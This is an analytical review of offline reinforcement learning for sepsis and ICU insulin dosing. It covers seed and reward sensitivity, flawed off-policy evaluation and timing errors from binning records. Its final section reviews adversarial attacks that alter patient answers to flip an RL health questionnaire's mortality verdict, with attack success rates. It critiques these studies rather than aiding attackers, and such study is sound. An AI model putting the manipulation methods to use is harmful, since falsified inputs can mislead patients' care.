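When Lu and colleagues changed only the random seed, the share of decisions without a vasopressor ranged from 27% to 48%. They compared totals rather than individual decisions, but the totals imply that the policies at the two extremes disagreed about whether to give the drug in at least 21% of hours. The share without fluids varied less, from 61% to 75%. The policies had similar estimated values, so those estimates gave little reason to prefer any of them.

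Deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to random seeds outside medicine too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments on simulated robots in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. It also reports that comparing algorithms on a set of Atari games with five runs each produces a false improvement more than half the time. In a game, developers can at least run each policy to see which does best.

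The effect of the time interval is less clear. The main text reports that moving from one-hour to four-hour intervals made the LSTM policy give vasopressors 40% more often, but the appendix shows a smaller rise, from 60% to 71% of decisions. Some increase would occur even if treatment didn't change, because a longer interval is more likely to contain some of the drug. The clinicians' share also rose, from 16% to 26%. Later papers, including *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), study interval length specifically.

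Lu and colleagues also tried long-term rewards. For patients who survived for a year, the reward was based on organ function at the end of the stay, measured by the SOFA score (0 to 24, higher for sicker patients). For patients who died sooner, it was based on hours survived. A constant C set the balance between the two. With C = 100, the policy gave the top fluid level 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the baseline. The long-term policies also varied more between random seeds.

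The reward formula may have contributed to the problem. As printed, it gives a one-year survivor log(1 + (24 − SOFA)/100), which is at most 0.22, and a patient who died after six months log(1.5), or 0.41. If the team trained the policy on this version, the reward was higher for some deaths than for survival.

### Rewards, scores and naive rules

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined how policies are scored rather than which doses they recommend. They compared ten policies for sepsis in MIMIC-III under three rewards. Four came from reinforcement learning and one from a network trained to imitate clinicians. The other five were naive rules that ignored the patient's condition, such as giving neither drug, giving the maximum dose of both, or choosing at random. With nine performance measures, 13 patient groups and five seeds, this came to 17,550 evaluations.

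The best-performing method depended on the reward. An ordinary deep Q-network ranked first most often when the reward was based on NEWS2, a warning score calculated from vital signs. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of actions that are rare in the data, ranked first most often when the reward was based only on survival. When the reward was based on SOFA and lactate, the imitation network outperformed every reinforcement learning algorithm.

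Some naive rules also scored higher than the clinicians. Under the NEWS2 reward, weighted importance sampling gave the clinicians a value of −4.39. A rule that drew doses at random, in the proportions clinicians had used overall, scored −3.78, marginally ahead of the best learned policy at −3.79. Luo and colleagues attribute such results to a fault in the evaluation method.

A table in Luo's thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), shows how the fault arises. Luo repeated the check with a recalibrated model of clinicians' behaviour. Under the survival reward of ±100, the clinicians scored 61.54, random dosing 86.00 and giving no drugs 84.29. A rule that chose at random between no drugs and maximum doses of both drugs also scored exactly 84.29. That number equals 100 × 0.99¹⁷, the discounted reward of a survivor with a full record of 18 four-hour intervals. Practically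 all the weight must therefore have fallen on survivors with full-length records, and the patients who died had almost no influence on the score. The doubly robust estimator put the no-drug rule at −0.91, which corresponds to roughly even odds of survival, so withholding the drugs from everyone looks much better than the clinicians' treatment under one estimator and much worse under the other.

Random dosing does not always score best. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) tested policies in a simulator of sepsis treatment based on MIMIC-III, where the random policy scored −8.27, far below the clinicians and every learned policy. A simulator avoids giving a few records all the weight, but its patients' responses to rare treatments are only as realistic as its model of them.

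Luo and colleagues found a group in which reinforcement learning looked better on nearly every measure. Among patients whose risk fell quickly but erratically, conservative Q-learning scored −1.9, against −3.0 for the imitation network and −3.41 for the clinicians. They see potential for individualised treatment in this result. But the group is defined by how patients' scores changed during the stay, so a doctor could not identify its members when choosing the first dose. It was also one of 12 subgroups the team examined.

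### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 and 2020 results come from an earlier generation of methods. Many newer algorithms penalise actions that clinicians rarely took, which should remove some of the more extreme policies. Recent studies have varied the reward, the interval or the patient summary one at a time, so the percentages that Lu and colleagues found may not hold for current systems.

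*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repetition that varies the reward. It applied the same conservative algorithm and network to 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database, and changed only the reward. One reward counted survival alone, and two added clinical risk scores. The fourth came from a language model that rated each discharge summary from 1, for a death after rapid deterioration, to 5, for a good recovery.

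The two policies had similar links to mortality. For each standard deviation by which actual care departed from the policy's advice, the odds of death were about 62% higher for the discharge-summary policy and 65% higher for the survival policy. The survival policy recommended more aggressive care. When the team retrained the policies on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, the order stayed the same, but the effects were smaller.

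This comparison is open to the same confounding by severity as the AI Clinician's mortality curves. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted such curves in 2018, they found a similar U shape for their learned policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. Tan and colleagues adjusted for severity at the start of the stay, and their random policy showed only weak associations, which lessens this concern. However, patients whose treatment departs from a low-dose policy have mostly received higher doses, so departures from it are naturally associated with heavier treatment. The study shows that the reward changes the doses but cannot determine which doses are better.

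Which deaths to count is also a design choice. The AI Clinician counted deaths within 90 days, while Luo and colleagues counted deaths in hospital. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, count only deaths in intensive care. They argue that if a patient dies 60 days after leaving, a policy may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. The concern is fair, but their definition also gives a policy full credit for a patient who leaves intensive care and dies on the ward the next day.

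Xu and colleagues also describe a theorem that could help separate a change of goal from a failure of learning. Let Φ(s) be any score for the patient's state, and add this term to the reward at every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole stay, the discounted terms cancel in pairs. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no treatment can change the patient's state on arrival. The best policy is therefore the same with or without the extra term. If a developer added such a term to a survival reward and retrained the policy, any change in doses would have to come from imperfect learning or a tie between equally good doses. Xu and colleagues use the idea differently, adding a penalty for each treatment, which changes the goal.

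Policies are also sensitive to how the patient's condition is summarized. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, 2025) trained one type of network to turn irregular measurements from MIMIC-III into a state. The resulting policy had an estimated return above 0.9 when the network's training was stable and about zero when it was unstable. The failure was therefore visible in the estimated return, unlike in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, where policies with different doses had nearly the same value.

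### Too little variation in treatment

So many policies may fit the same records partly because the records contain little information about the effects of different doses. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested this with 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and a multi-hospital database. They trained 81 models to predict how a patient's severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the doses clinicians gave in that period, and others did not. If doses varied enough to affect the outcome, knowing them should have improved the predictions.

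The models were about as accurate without the doses as with them. Replacing the real doses with zeros or with shuffled doses from other patients changed the average error by no more than 0.1 standard deviations. Yet separate models trained to predict the doses from the patient's condition did poorly. Park and colleagues conclude that clinicians' treatment did vary, but not enough to produce measurable differences in outcome.

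Other explanations are possible, and the team acknowledges several. The models may have failed to use the doses well, or the method for filling in missing data may have made patients look more alike than they were. Averaging over two million hourly records could also hide a large effect at a few critical moments. The effect would also be hidden if doctors gave more vasopressor to patients who were about to deteriorate and the drug prevented it, because those patients would then look like everyone else. The experiment therefore shows that the dose effect is hard to find in these records, but not that the dose doesn't matter.

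An effect that is hard to detect is also hard for a policy to learn, though. Suppose that in one state clinicians gave a low dose 990 times and a high dose 10 times, and that 80% of patients survive on either. The estimated survival rate will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rate for the low dose, but only within about 25 points for the high dose. Whether the policy recommends the high dose then depends largely on which ten patients happened to receive it. The AI Clinician had an average of about ten intervals for each pair of state and action. Reliably detecting a real difference between 80% and 85% survival would require about 900 patients on each dose, and the two groups would have to be alike in everything else that affects survival.

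A neural network extrapolates from similar patients to fill the gaps left by this shortage, and the random seed, type of network and state summary all influence how it does so. More records from the same hospital will not help much if its doctors keep following the same guidelines. Useful variation arises when similar patients receive different doses for reasons unrelated to their prognosis, such as doctors' differing habits or random assignment in a trial.

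### Equally good policies, or errors

Disagreement between policies may not be a fault. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that a single goal can have several optimal policies that follow different strategies. If two doses work equally well, retraining may switch between them without harming anyone. Luo and colleagues concede that their analysis ignored this possibility, although they doubt that vastly different doses could both be optimal for the same patient.

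The reply may well be right for many small differences in fluid. But equal estimated values don't justify it, because the same estimates favoured giving the maximum of both drugs most of the time. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same under many settings and having experts check them. The expert check is essential because retrained policies can agree on a mistake, as their LSTM and GRU policies did. Both recommended vasopressors for the least ill patients five to seven times as often as doctors gave them, and both rarely recommended the high doses that doctors commonly gave the sickest patients.

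Better evidence would start with the decisions on which the retrained policies differ. If clinicians have often used both doses in similar patients, researchers can estimate the difference in survival and check whether the margin of error rules out a harmful difference. If clinicians have rarely used one of the doses, researchers cannot estimate the difference from the records, and a policy should flag this or offer no advice. A simulator can help test this method because the true value of every policy is known. *EpiCare*, a benchmark that simulates courses of treatment, lets researchers compare both learning algorithms and evaluation methods. In Luo's thesis, no algorithm consistently performed best across the four simulated treatment tasks, and recurrent networks that track the patient's history did not reliably outperform simpler ones.

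*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) looks directly at cases with many reasonable options. Its system, trained on 21,065 patients from MIMIC-IV, had an estimated overall advantage over clinicians of 2.97 points (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). Where many treatments were viable, the estimate favoured clinicians by 1.70 points, with an interval from 4.97 points in their favour to 3.72 in the system's. This would be consistent with the choice mattering less in such cases, but the interval is too wide to show that the options are equivalent. A pre-registered randomised test then examined how the advice affected clinicians' decisions. That test can show whether clinicians decide better with the system, but not whether two different doses lead to the same survival.

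Only a trial that assigns patients to the competing policies could settle that directly. With mortality around 20%, the trial would need roughly 7,000 patients in each group to show that two policies differ by less than 2 percentage points in mortality.

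## Timing errors in sepsis and insulin training data

Most of the retraining experiments treated the prepared patient records as correct. But preparation can introduce errors, because binning events into time intervals discards their order within each interval. Data used to train a treatment algorithm need to show whether a measurement came before or after a dose.

### How an average can reverse cause and effect

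In an invented case, an intensive-care patient has an average blood pressure of 78 mm Hg between 4:00 and 8:00. Just after 8:00 the pressure drops to 52. Doctors start a vasopressor at 9:00, and the patient recovers. The hourly averages from 8:00 to noon are 52, 68, 76 and 76, and the pressure stays at 76 through the afternoon while the drug continues.

With four-hour bins, the morning becomes a single row of data with an average pressure of 68 and a vasopressor. Three of the four values in that average were measured after the drug was started, so doctors appear to have given it to a patient with adequate pressure. Critics have raised this problem with the AI Clinician's four-hour intervals.

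Suppose a second patient has the same collapse and gets the same drug at the same time, but doesn't respond. The pressure stays at 52 all morning, and the patient later dies. Both patients had a pressure of 52 when their doctors decided to treat them, but the first patient's row shows a vasopressor given at 68, followed by survival, while the second's shows one given at 52, followed by death. From enough rows like these, the algorithm will learn that the drug helps patients with adequate pressure and fails those with low pressure.

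This error is a form of look-ahead, the use of information from after a decision to describe the situation before it. It also makes the policy impossible to run as trained. A doctor who wants advice at 8:00 cannot supply the average for 8:00 to noon, so the software has to use the average for the previous four hours, even though the policy was trained on averages for the four hours after each decision.

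### Misaligned sepsis studies and a proposed repair

Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo described this misalignment in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the sepsis papers they examined paired each interval's summary with the treatment from the same interval. Some of their earlier work had the same fault.

Developers seem to have carried the habit over from models that predict risk. A model that predicts risk at noon can safely use everything measured up to noon, because the outcome comes later. For a treatment policy, the timing of the decision also matters, and the decision may fall anywhere in the interval.

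Tang and colleagues found that the flawed policies would overtreat or undertreat patients in nearly half of all states. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two correctly aligned policies would disagree. Gottesman and colleagues changed about three quarters of their policy's choices just by restarting the clustering, so some of the disagreement may not come from timing errors.

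The finding about evaluation is more worrying, because developers normally prepare their test records with the same code as their training records. In the invented case, the test set would also contain survivors who received the drug "at 68" and patients who received it "at 52" and died. The policy would score well in off-policy evaluation because the test data would contain the same false pattern it had learned from.

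The proposed fix shifts the actions back by one step, pairing each summary with the treatment in the following interval. For the invented patient, the average from 4:00 to 8:00 is paired with the vasopressor given between 8:00 and noon. The state then contains only information that doctors had at 8:00, so a hospital could supply it.

In simulations based on clinical data, a policy learned from misaligned records did not change mortality, while the shift lowered it by 8–10%. It is unclear from Emory's account whether this fall is relative or absolute. If 20% of patients normally die, a relative fall would bring mortality to about 18%, and an absolute one to between 10% and 12%. A relative fall is far more plausible, because Park and colleagues could find little effect of dose in real records. Either way, the gain depends on how realistically the simulated patients respond to treatment.

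### When the shift creates a reversal of its own

The hypothetical morning also shows a weakness in the repair. The collapse happened after 8:00, so the average for the previous interval misses it and is a reassuring 78.

| Version of the morning | Pressure before treatment (mm Hg) | Treatment | Pressure afterwards (mm Hg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual events | 52 | Vasopressor | 76 |
| Summary and treatment from the same interval | 68 | Vasopressor | 76 |
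| Treatment shifted by one step | 78 | Vasopressor | 68 |

After the shift, doctors appear to have given a vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was normal and then fell by 10. The collapse that prompted the drug now looks like part of its effect. Same-interval pairing understates the drug's benefit in this case, but the shift makes the drug look harmful.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this could happen in real records. In MIMIC-IV data from 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin infusions, they looked for pairs in which a glucose reading preceded an appropriate change in the insulin rate. A pair was either a reading above 10.0 mmol/L followed by a higher rate, or a reading below 3.9 mmol/L followed by a lower rate or a stop. They found 39,342 high-glucose pairs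 and 2,049 low-glucose pairs.

More than 70% of the pairs fell within a single interval, so binning with the shift reversed their apparent order. The share was already high with one-hour intervals and rose with longer ones, because staff reacted quickly. The median delay between a high reading and the insulin change was 14 minutes. If an interval boundary is equally likely to fall at any moment, two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour interval with probability 1 − 14/60, or 77%. For a four-hour interval, the probability is 1 − 14/240, or 94%. It drops below 10% only when intervals are shorter than 16 minutes.

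An algorithm can still learn the right association from some reversed pairs. If a patient's glucose was 12 in the previous interval and 13 in the current one, the shifted record still pairs high glucose with a higher insulin rate. Reversed pairs are harmful when a sudden change follows an interval that looks normal. The 70% figure includes both kinds of pairs, so it overstates how many would mislead an algorithm.

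Frost and colleagues also found that averages often hid dangerous readings. Glucose readings of 3.0 and 12.0 average to 7.5, which is within the normal range, though the patient's glucose has been both too low and too high. Many intervals also contained two or more insulin changes, which binning averaged into a single dose that nobody had chosen.

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, had already argued that dividing records into fixed time steps produces a form of confounding. The shifted row fits that description because the collapse influenced both the treatment and the later pressure but is missing from the state. Unlike the mottled skin in an earlier example, the collapse was in the hospital's records, but data preparation removed it.

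The two 2026 papers make different comparisons, so both can be right. Tang and colleagues found shifted records better than misaligned ones. Frost and colleagues applied the recommended shift when they binned their data, then compared the result with records that kept their natural timing. If the sepsis simulator also moved in fixed steps, nothing could happen within a step, so the reversal could not have appeared in its results. The shift is worth making because it removes look-ahead, but it doesn't restore events hidden by averaging.

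### Shorter intervals

Shortening the intervals would be a simpler remedy. Lu and colleagues found that switching between one-hour and four-hour intervals changed how often a policy gave vasopressors, but did not establish which interval was better. Yingchuan Sun and Shengpu Tang ran a more controlled comparison in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They prepared the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III in steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, with treatments already shifted by one step.

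A policy that acts hourly is hard to compare with one that acts every eight hours, because each is normally tested on different data. Sun and Tang therefore translated doses between step sizes and tested policies of every step size on every version of the data. When a policy had longer steps than the test data, they repeated its dose over the shorter steps. When it had shorter steps, they used its first dose and assumed that it continued.

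The table gives the percentage survival estimated by weighted importance sampling for policies that used similar past patients to judge which treatments clinicians might plausibly choose. The clinicians' figure was 94.1%.

| Step size in training | Tested on 1-hour data | 2-hour data | 4-hour data | 8-hour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
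| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. The evidence for this is weak. The 95% intervals overlap heavily, and only one of the 16 policies had a lower bound above the clinicians' figure, by 0.03 points. A second set of policies, which used a neural network to estimate the clinicians' likely choices, produced a different ranking and scored below the clinicians more often.

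Shorter steps also make importance sampling less reliable, because an 80-hour record contains ten eight-hour decisions but 80 one-hour decisions. The one-hour policy's estimate on one-hour data had an effective sample size of about 48, so it was roughly as precise as an average over 48 patients, although the test set held about 2,750. At the cohort's death rate of 5.9%, 48 patients would include about three deaths. On eight-hour data, the effective sample size for the same step size was about 341.

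The differences between the policies largely disappeared on coarse test data. On four-hour data, fitted Q-evaluation gave all four step sizes the same value, 95.30. An hourly policy cannot benefit from more frequent observations if the test data update only every four hours and the evaluation holds its first dose constant in between. Even the finest data in the study had one-hour steps, long enough to reverse most of the insulin pairs that Frost and colleagues found. The comparison therefore cannot measure how much harm the timing errors do.

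### A trial on virtual patients

A simulator avoids this difficulty because researchers can run a trained policy with realistic timing and observe the result. Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials. Their 30 virtual patients were equally divided among adults, adolescents and children. They used 18 for training, six to decide when to stop training, and the other six for the final test.

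Each simulated stay lasted up to 48 hours. The policy's inputs were the patient's glucose, current insulin rate, recent carbohydrate intake and the time of day, and its output was a new insulin rate. Each rate lasted for a random period between ten minutes and two hours. The reward was positive for glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L, with a heavy penalty if glucose became so extreme that the stay ended early.

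A separate algorithm, which had learned by experimenting on the simulator, played the part of a competent but imperfect clinician. It generated ten million ten-minute steps of training data. Frost and colleagues prepared these data in four ways:

- The unprocessed version kept the actual time between decisions.
- The interpolated version treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so that a two-hour infusion became 12 decisions to give the same dose.
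- Two binned versions averaged the measurements and doses over two or four hours.

They then trained three offline algorithms on each version, repeating every combination with 50 random seeds. Behavioural cloning only imitated the simulated clinician. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning were designed to improve on the clinician's decisions while staying close to treatments in the data.

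Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on unprocessed data. They did worse with interpolated data, worse again with two-hour bins and worst with four-hour bins. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician, with scores up to 60% below those of policies trained on unprocessed data. A random policy scores 0 and the best observed policy scores 1, so percentage differences in score do not translate directly into harm to patients.

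Averaging can badly distort a treatment, as the imitation policies show. When they learned from binned data, almost all their simulated stays ended early because glucose fell below 0.6 mmol/L or rose above 33.3 mmol/L. The policies imitated average doses paired with average measurements from an earlier period, a pairing the simulated clinician never used, so they lacked the caution that imitating a clinician would normally provide.

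Fitted Q-evaluation failed to detect the problem because it can only predict how a policy would perform in the environment its data describe. With binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. With unprocessed and interpolated data, its predictions were reasonably accurate. It had also ranked policies well in the sepsis simulator of Tang and Wiens, where the data matched the environment in which the policies would act.

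Part of the drop may come from the test's design. Each rate lasted 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour bin merged nearly four decisions. A policy trained on such bins then had to act every ten minutes to two hours, and no version of the test let it act every four hours on four-hour averages, as a hospital might. The results therefore reflect both damage to the training data and a mismatch between the schedules of training and use. The mismatch may also explain some of the false optimism, since fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns for a four-hour schedule. Frost and colleagues consider the mismatch part of the danger because real wards do not follow a fixed schedule. They are right, but separating the two causes would show how much a fixed schedule could help.

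The simulator's random delays were also unrealistic because they did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas doctors and nurses return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The policies had only four pieces of information about each patient, and the dozens of measurements in a sepsis record might make up for some of the information lost to averaging. Frost and colleagues also did not test policies that, like the AI Clinician, plan with an explicit transition table. The size of the effect in sepsis is therefore unknown.

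### How rarely anyone tests the finished policies

The false optimism matters because most developers have no other evidence. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three included a prospective trial in people. According to the list of studies in a preprint of the paper, the three trials concerned brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, glucose control in type 2 diabetes, and incontinence after prostate surgery, and none tested a policy for sepsis.

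Forty-three of the 50 studies converted their data to fixed intervals. Sixteen of these used only four-hour intervals, and 11 used one-hour intervals. Of the other seven studies, three already had regularly spaced data, and three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced. Only one, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, explicitly modelled the time between decisions. The list may not be complete, but a few missing studies would hardly change the imbalance.

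### Keeping the natural intervals

Frost and colleagues instead recommend a semi-Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process moves to the next state after one fixed step, while a semi-Markov process also models the time Δ until the next decision. Its transition model is p(s′, Δ | s, a), the joint probability of the next state and the delay. For the invented patient, the data would contain a pressure of 52, a vasopressor at 9:00, and then the pressure and elapsed time when doctors next reconsidered the dose, without averaging the pressures from before and after treatment.

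The Q-learning update needs two changes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ^Δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward r now sums everything collected while the treatment was in force, with later rewards discounted more. With ten-minute time steps and rewards p₁, p₂ and so on at each step, r = p₁ + γp₂ + … + γ^(Δ−1) p_Δ, where Δ is the number of steps until the next decision. The value of the next state is discounted by γ^Δ. If that state is worth 80 and γ is 0.99 per step, it contributes 79.2 when the next decision comes after ten minutes, and 80 × 0.99¹², or about 70.9, when it comes after two hours. When every delay lasts one step, the formula reduces to ordinary Q-learning.

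The larger benefit is that the algorithm learns how long a dose may have to last. An insulin rate that is safe for ten minutes may cause dangerously low glucose if nobody adjusts it for two hours. Policies trained on interpolated data had learned to choose doses that could be corrected every ten minutes, which may be why they did badly when the next correction came later. They also did worse than expected in a version of the simulator that allowed a decision every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulated over the many decisions and led to states absent from the training data.

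*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi and Wu, 2022) had earlier adapted three offline algorithms in this way. In test environments with variable timing, only the semi-Markov versions learned the best policy. The paper reported similar results on trial data about warfarin for preventing strokes.

The method is harder to apply to hospital records than to a simulator. Frost and colleagues' simulated data marked every decision, including decisions to keep the same dose. In a hospital, a nurse who checks a patient's glucose and keeps the infusion the same may not record that decision. If researchers count only dose changes as decisions, the algorithm will not learn when it was right to keep the same dose, but counting every measurement would include many that nobody used to make a decision.

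A policy also learns the delays typical of the hospital that supplied its data. On a ward with fewer nurses, the same insulin rate may run for longer, which is a distribution shift even if the patients are identical. Developers can test for this in a simulator by lengthening the delays after training. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) warns that existing continuous-time methods do not explicitly guarantee safety throughout the period between interventions. A patient's glucose could fall dangerously low and recover before the next decision, and a good total reward could hide this.

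Natural intervals are also only as accurate as the recorded times, and staff sometimes enter data after the event. The median delay between a high glucose reading and the insulin change is 14 minutes, so entering the reading 15 minutes late can reverse the recorded order of the two events even before binning.

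## A health questionnaire under altered answers

A policy trained on sound records can still give bad advice if the data about a new patient are wrong. The patient may misremember a diagnosis, a nurse may mistype an age, or someone may alter an entry on purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) tested deliberate alterations on an adaptive questionnaire, a policy that chooses each question based on the answers so far.

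### How the questionnaire chooses

*Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning* (Shaham, Zahavy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the questionnaire, AdaptiveFS. It uses answers to the National Health Interview Survey, an annual government survey, to predict whether an American adult will die within four years.

The state consists of a list of answers, with a zero for every question not yet asked, and a mask of the same length, with a 1 for each question already asked and a 0 for the rest. The mask distinguishes a "no", which is also coded as zero, from an unasked question. The policy has 51 possible actions, one for each of the 50 questions and one for stopping to give a verdict. It receives the person's age, sex and race at the start.

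A second neural network, the guesser, turns the state into a probability of death. When the policy stops, its reward is the probability the guesser assigned to the actual outcome. If the guesser assigned a 0.8 probability of death and the person died, the reward is 0.8. The policy learns to choose the questions that most improve the guesser's prediction. Using ten pieces of information per person, the system reached an AUC of 0.865, meaning a randomly chosen person who died had an 86.5% chance of being rated at higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

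Shaham and colleagues give the example of a woman of 61 and a man of 60. The policy asked both about liver disease. The woman had none, and the policy then asked whether her health was poor, whether she had trouble going out and whether she had ever had cancer. The man had a liver condition, and the policy then asked whether his health was excellent and what he had been doing the week before. The guesser estimated her risk of death at 13% and his at 76%. Several of their answers differed, so the example shows how the questions branch but not how much one false answer would change the estimated risk.

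Shaham and colleagues call this sequence of questions and answers fully transparent. A doctor can see everything the verdict was based on, but two neural networks choose the questions and weigh the replies. The percentages also can't be read as real risks, because the training drew deaths and survivals equally often, while fewer than 5% of people in the survey died within four years. If the guesser is accurate for that artificial mix, its 76% corresponds to a real risk of about 13%.

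### Small changes that add up

Attacks on a network like the guesser start from its loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For small changes δᵢ to the inputs xᵢ, a first-order approximation gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to input i. If no input may move by more than ε, the worst choice moves each one by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With n inputs and an average slope of size m, the loss rises by εmn. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why image classifiers fail on pictures that look unchanged to a person.

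Suppose that n is 50, every slope has size 0.02 and ε is 0.1. Each change adds only 0.002 to the loss, but together they add 0.1. If the same changes had random directions, most would cancel and the typical total would be about 0.014, a seventh as much. The ratio of the two totals grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With eight questionnaire answers, a deliberate attack adds only about three times as much to the loss as random changes do, a smaller advantage than it would have with an image.

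The linear approximation is more useful for finding attacks than for fully explaining why they work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are considerably nonlinear even within small input changes, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random direction.

### What the sequence adds

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to use such changes against trained reinforcement learning policies. In Atari games, shifting the brightness of each pixel by at most 0.1% of its range often cut a policy's score by half or more. Changes designed against one policy also harmed others trained separately for the same game. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) showed that disturbing about a quarter of the steps, at moments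 when the policy strongly preferred one action, did as much damage as disturbing all of them. Timing matters because some wrong moves do no harm, such as those made in Pong while the ball is far from the paddle.

A false answer in a questionnaire lasts longer than a false image in Pong, because new video frames soon replace the image, while the answer stays in the state until the verdict. The false answer can also keep the policy from asking the questions that would have exposed it. If the 60-year-old man had denied his liver condition, the policy might have followed a different line of questions. It could not have returned to the original line by asking about his liver again, because AdaptiveFS blocks any question it has already asked.

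The first-order formula misses this effect because it holds the set of questions fixed. When two possible questions have nearly equal Q-values, a slight change in an earlier answer can change which one is asked, and so change everything the guesser sees afterwards. The switch may be harmless if both questions are equally informative. Shaham and colleagues found some resilience of this kind when they revealed one randomly chosen extra answer at the start of each interview. The AUC fell only from 0.865 to 0.862. But the extra answers were true, so the test did not measure how the policy performs with false ones.

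### Liu's attacks on AdaptiveFS

Liu rebuilt AdaptiveFS with 182,630 survey records, training it on interviews from 2005 to 2009 and testing it on interviews from 2010 and 2011. On unaltered answers, it had an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 89%. Only 4.5% of the people died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been 95.5% accurate. The model's lower accuracy probably reflects the balanced training, which helps it identify more of the deaths but also produces more false alarms.

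Liu then took 1,000 correctly classified records and used six standard attack methods to look for altered answers that would reverse the classification. Liu tested seven values of ε, the largest permitted change, from 0.1 to 2.0, on a scale where every answer lies between −1 and 1. Each method's success rate rose with ε.

| Attack method | Lowest success rate (%) | Highest (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
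| FGSM (one step) | 18.4 | 57.4 | 33.1 |
| BIM | 21.8 | 66.6 | 40.2 |
| PGD | 23.2 | 71.8 | 44.6 |
| DeepFool | 27.9 | 79.1 | 48.8 |
| C&W | 27.8 | 85.2 | 53.9 |
| AutoAttack (a combination) | 36.5 | 91.1 | 64.7 |

The paper's headline range, 33.08% to 64.70%, averages results over all seven sizes of change. These averages mean little, because a change of 2.0 spans the whole scale and can turn any answer into any other. Success at that size shows only that some other set of answers leads to the opposite verdict, which is true of every useful questionnaire. Liu acknowledges that someone would notice an age of 20 changed to 60.

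The results for ε = 0.1 are more worrying. A change of that size amounts to about three years of age or 1.5 points of body mass index, yet the strongest attack reversed 36.5% of correct verdicts, which would lower the accuracy from 89% to about 57%. But most of the 50 items are yes-or-no answers coded as −1 or 1, so a respondent could not enter a value such as 0.9. The published procedure does not convert such values back to valid codes. If the software accepted only valid answers, every change smaller than 1.0 to a yes-or-no item would disappear, and the attack could alter only the few items measured on a longer scale.

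The reported size of the alterations is also puzzling. FGSM moves each answer it alters by the full ε, so altering k answers produces a total change of length ε√k. The seven values of ε average 0.89, and Liu reports an average length of 0.905, about what altering a single answer would produce. Either later corrections undid most of the changes, or Liu calculated the length differently. If the attacks ended up changing only one answer, their success had little to do with the accumulation of many small changes.

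### Plausible records, different patients

Altered answers are easier to spot than altered pixels, so Liu wrote 247 rules to keep the records medically plausible. The rules limited individual values and excluded implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man. The abstract reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible records. In the results, that figure is the share of test configurations, not altered records, that passed the limits on individual values (41 of 42, from six methods at seven sizes). Thirty-five of the 42 configurations preserved the expected correlations between answers.

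Some of the rules are clinically doubtful. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 mm Hg for anyone under 60, although many people that age have higher readings, which matter for their risk. The paper's example of a plausible change, from 120 to 144, would break this rule for a 45-year-old patient. The rule can't have affected the results, because the 50 survey items don't include blood pressure. They also don't include blood glucose, which other rules cover.

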